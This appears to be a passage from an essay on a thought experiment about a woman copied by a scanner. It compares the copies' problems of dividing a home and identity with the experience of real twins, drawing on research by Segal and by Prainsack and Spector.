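Being alike might not help copies divide things up. Similarity is useful when two people need to make the same choice, such as where to meet if they lose each other in a town, but it gets in the way when they need to make different ones. If both copies offer to give up the house, nobody has it, and if both insist on keeping it, they are stuck. Two copies who always acted identically would keep making the same offer at the same moment until something outside them, such as a coin toss, made them act differently. Real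 twins have usually solved this problem by adulthood. Segal notes that one twin often becomes more outgoing or assertive than the other when they are around other people.

Twins also never have to learn that they are the copy, and a child who finds out that she is a twin loses nothing by it. Maria's copy would wake up expecting to go home, and someone would have to tell her that Paul, the bank and the neighbours all thought of another woman as Maria. She would have lost her home and her place in the family, though philosophers may disagree about whether those people were right. The twins Prainsack and Spector interviewed can't tell us how she would take this, because they had always been twins.

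Maria could try to prevent some of this by deciding who gets what before the scan. If she thought she might wake up as either woman, she would have a selfish reason to make both lives bearable. But she might leave the copy very little if she was certain she would be the one who got up from the scanner, and the copy would remember making that decision.
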